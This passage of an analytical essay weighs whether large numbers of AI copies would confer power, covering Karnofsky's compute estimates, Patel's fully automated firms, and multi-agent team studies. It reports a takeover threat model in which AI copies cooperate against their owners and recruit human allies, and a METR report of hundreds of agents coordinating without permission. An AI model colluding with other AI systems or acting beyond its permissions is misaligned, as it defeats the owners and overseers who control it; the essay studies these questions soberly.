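Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could be just as dangerous without any of these powers. He supposed that an AI system was merely as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. Training such a system would cost far more than running it, so its makers could afterwards use the same computing power to run a great many copies. Karnofsky based his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He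 assumed that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, a workforce about 6% the size of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the ones they had.

The inputs are guesses, and Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. But even if each copy needed a hundred times as much as he assumes, there would still be 3 million of them, more than the active and reserve members of the US armed forces. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. (An AI *agent* is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such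 as a web browser.) Thirty thousand is a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's number, though it covers only one platform at one company.

Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems would cooperate with one another. He asks what would happen if, "for some weird reason", they worked together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reason to later posts. He accepts that many companies and governments would have AI, but argues that this balance of power would not protect people if the systems sided with one another against their owners. Barak and Edelman instead expect humans to be able to use other AI systems as tools. The evidence so far is mixed. Language models in repeated games ranged from frequent cooperation to almost constant defection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had coordinated without permission during an evaluation.

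### Fully automated firms

Patel applied the same idea to business in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He was "25% sure" that it roughly described the future. His example is a version of Google in which AI systems do all the work, including the chief executive Sundar Pichai's.

Such a firm could copy its best engineers, or a whole team that already worked well together, and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of the AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. Patel thinks this would remove the problem of employees pursuing their own interests instead of the firm's. A central system, which he calls "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything its copies saw, whereas human chief executives have to rely on reports their subordinates have filtered.

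Patel, following the writer Gwern Branwen, also argues that an automated firm could copy itself, change a few things and keep the version that did best. A successful human company can't copy itself this way, because its habits and know-how depend on particular people.

Henrich's model of cultural learning suggests that if software copies perfectly, no skill is lost in copying and skill grows in a population of any size. But going from 1,000 copies to 1 million would less than double the gain, because the gain depends on the logarithm of the population. Identical copies that all try the same thing would also produce few lucky improvements, so the firm would need to make its copies explore different approaches, as Derex and Boyd's less connected groups did.

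Patel doesn't think one giant firm would inevitably absorb the economy. According to the economist Ronald Coase, firms exist because organising work internally can cost less than buying it on the market, so cheaper internal communication should make firms larger. But a firm that plans everything internally may lose track of what customers want, and its own plans can't provide the check that profits and losses do.

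Patel's firm also depends partly on a superior mind at the top. He suggests it might make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar's strategic thinking, including simulations of five-year plans. Barak and Edelman have doubts about long-term strategy, so they would expect poor returns from this, but not from copying engineers, whose work the firm could test immediately. By May 2026, when he wrote his essay on power, Patel expected automated firms to win through ordinary competition and did not expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

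### Do AI agents gain from working together?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Some teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, some debated as equals, and some combined the two. In the fourth kind, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers together. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

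| Task | Single agent's success | Highest reported team success | Kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Debate | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Debate | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | Separate | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Combined | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Combined | −39.1% |

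The change averaged −0.3% across all the tasks and kinds of team. Financial analysis divides naturally into parts. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third studies the company's operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent makes an object in Minecraft by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. A team might give one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although both were already easy to see, and use up its budget on messages. Agents that worked separately did worst at the Minecraft task, with 17% success.

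Teams rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, perhaps because that agent left fewer mistakes for the others to correct. This rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software and command-line work. It is less certain than that result suggests, because the statistical effect behind it was no longer significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for having only six sets of tasks. The debating teams' gain on office tasks is also an exception to the rule.

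Several studies in 2026 found that teams of AI agents often look better than they are because they use more computing. Five agents that exchange messages for two rounds produce about ten answers, and a single model might also do better with ten attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies to account for this difference. Teams had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but they lost their lead in 53 of these when the single model also had several attempts. Compared with single models given several attempts or a similar amount of computing, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate.

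In one of the nine studies, agents were less accurate after a debate than when they simply voted. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time. When five agents answered separately and a program took the majority answer, accuracy rose to 74.7%, but after the agents debated, it was only 71.5%. If the debate had been compared only with a single attempt, it would have seemed to add 4.5 points, even though a vote before the debate was more accurate.

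The reason may be the one that makes a human a poor partner for a strong engine. Suppose 75% of agents start with the right answer, and a round of debate persuades a fifth of the wrong ones to change to it but a tenth of the right ones to abandon it. The share who are right then falls to

75% + 0.2 × 25% − 0.1 × 75% = 72.5%

With these rates, debate helps only if fewer than two-thirds of the agents were right to begin with.

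Discussion is more useful when each agent knows something the others don't, as traders in a market do. If all the agents have read the same documents, they can't give each other new evidence, though they may still point out a mistake. But agents also have to use what they hear. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a multiple-choice problem among several agents, their debates did worse than random guessing among the four options.

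Passing work between agents can also lose information. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require several facts, giving each the same amount of computation for reasoning. Single agents matched or beat five kinds of team unless the researchers made the supplied text hard enough for a single agent to use. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from, so a single agent that reads the whole text well has nothing to gain from another agent's summary.

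But agents don't always read everything well, especially during long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats the choice between one agent and several as a trade-off between losing track of a long task and losing information when handing it over. For example, suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of its first five steps right, a 98% chance for each of the next five, and one percentage point less for every five steps after that. A team passes the task to a fresh agent every five steps, and each handover succeeds 95% of the time. Both would finish about 86% of ten-step tasks. With twenty steps, the single agent would finish 60% and the team 70%.

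These experiments mostly concern how to divide a given amount of computing, whereas Karnofsky and Patel expect the total to grow enormously. Their argument doesn't require the copies to be good at discussion. If an accounting firm has a thousand clients with unrelated accounts, a thousand copies can serve them without communicating. The experiments also don't test Patel's idea of merging what copies have learned; the agents in Kim and colleagues' study communicated in ordinary text. The strongest models in that study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

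### The limits of numbers

Copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and on half of all questions every copy gives the same answer, right or wrong. On the other half, the copies err independently, so a large enough vote corrects nearly all their errors. The vote will still be wrong 0.5 × 20%, or 10%, of the time, however many copies are added. A shared weakness also helps opponents, since a player who learned to capture KataGo's ring-shaped groups of stones could beat every copy that had the flaw.

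Mixing different models might reduce shared errors, but mixing didn't help much in Kim and colleagues' small test. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

Coordination also takes more effort as teams grow. Kim and colleagues estimated the number of turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, that a team of *n* agents needs:

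turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with the 7 that a single agent actually took. In their tests of teams of up to nine agents, one older model did best with seven agents and worse with more. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in building applications, each agent used the least computing when there were about eight of them, although the total computing used kept rising as agents were added.

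The formula would predict about 140 million turns for a task with 30,000 agents, but this isn't a realistic forecast, because nobody would ask 30,000 agents to debate one problem. A large human firm divides its staff into departments so that most employees never have to speak to one another, and an automated firm could do the same. Patel's firm would then face familiar management problems, including how to divide the work so that departments don't need to consult each other constantly.

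### Access and authority

Even a well-organised population of agents needs access to bank accounts, factories and confidential records, and people or institutions usually have to grant it. In Luuk's formula, more copies can't make up for a lack of control. The AI systems in Karnofsky's own scenarios also rely on human help, recruiting allies to rent property and computers for them.

Karnofsky thinks people would provide most of the access voluntarily, because using AI is profitable. Companies would let AI systems make important decisions, and armed forces might let them operate drones. If he is right, useful systems would gain authority through ordinary business, so the need for human cooperation would restrain AI systems much less than Patel's view of power suggests.

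Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI would replace existing institutions so smoothly. In *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026 by the same institute as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, they compare AI with markets and bureaucracies. All three help people deal with a complicated world by simplifying it. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and an official statistic reduces millions of lives to one number. These simplifications always leave something out, and they often favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let merchants buy grain without inspecting it, but also let the owners of grain elevators mix good grain with poor until the batch just qualified for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense.

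Farrell and Shalizi dispute that a large organisation's main problem is getting subordinates to carry out orders faithfully. Much coordination happens without orders, as people at every level adjust to what others are doing. Leaders also have to choose between conflicting goals. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to balance military needs against civilian ones, and no calculation could determine how many lorries a tank was worth. A more intelligent system could predict the effects of each choice more accurately, but somebody would still have to decide which goals mattered more.

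Reports to the centre can also be misleading. Chinese leaders promoted provincial officials based partly on economic growth, so officials learned to manipulate the growth figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar manipulation if leaders rely on AI-generated reports, since officials can influence the documents the AI reads.

These objections apply more strongly to governments than to Patel's firm. A firm can often settle trade-offs by asking which option makes more money, and copies that want the firm to succeed would have no careers of their own to advance by hiding bad news. But suppliers, customers, regulators and shareholders would still have their own interests. Patel acknowledges in a footnote that shareholders, who would know almost nothing about the firm, would find it harder than ever to supervise managers who knew everything about it.

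Farrell and Shalizi also call it a category error to regard large models as early versions of self-motivated agents. METR's finding is some evidence against this, though agents may act without permission while pursuing a task people gave them, which doesn't require motives of their own.

### What could tell these views apart?

Suppose one firm has 1,000 agents that get each step of a task right 90% of the time, and its rival has 5,000 agents that get each step right 80% of the time. Each agent attempts one task, which succeeds only if every step is right.

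| Steps in the task | Successes with the better model | Successes with more agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 590 | 1,638 |
| 20 | 122 | 58 |

Using more agents works better for short tasks, while using a better model works better for long ones in which nobody can correct errors along the way. If superior intelligence matters most, firms with the best model should gain ground fastest in long tasks of this kind, such as designing a new drug or a computer chip, and rivals should be unable to catch up by running more copies of a weaker model. If Karnofsky and Patel are right about the advantage of numbers, firms that deploy many adequate agents should overtake firms with a slightly better model and few computers. Patel's account also implies that what one copy learns should soon improve the work of all the others.

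So far, small experiments suggest that the quality of AI agents matters more than their number. In Kim and colleagues' study, more capable models did better in every kind of team, while the number of agents had no clear effect on average. But the researchers held the computing budget fixed, so they couldn't observe the main advantage that Karnofsky and Patel expect from having many agents.

Data from real firms will be hard to interpret because the developer of the best model tends to attract the most customers and can then afford the most computers. Sudden changes would be more informative. If model quality is decisive, the relative positions of a developer's customers should change little when they all receive the same better model on the same day. A shortage of computers that forces one firm to halve its number of agents would test how much the number of agents matters.

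Farrell and Shalizi's view suggests comparing organisations that use the same model and the same number of agents. For example, two hospitals might buy identical systems, but only one lets its agents order tests and change appointments without waiting for staff. If that hospital improved much more than the other, neither the quality of the model nor the number of copies could explain the difference.
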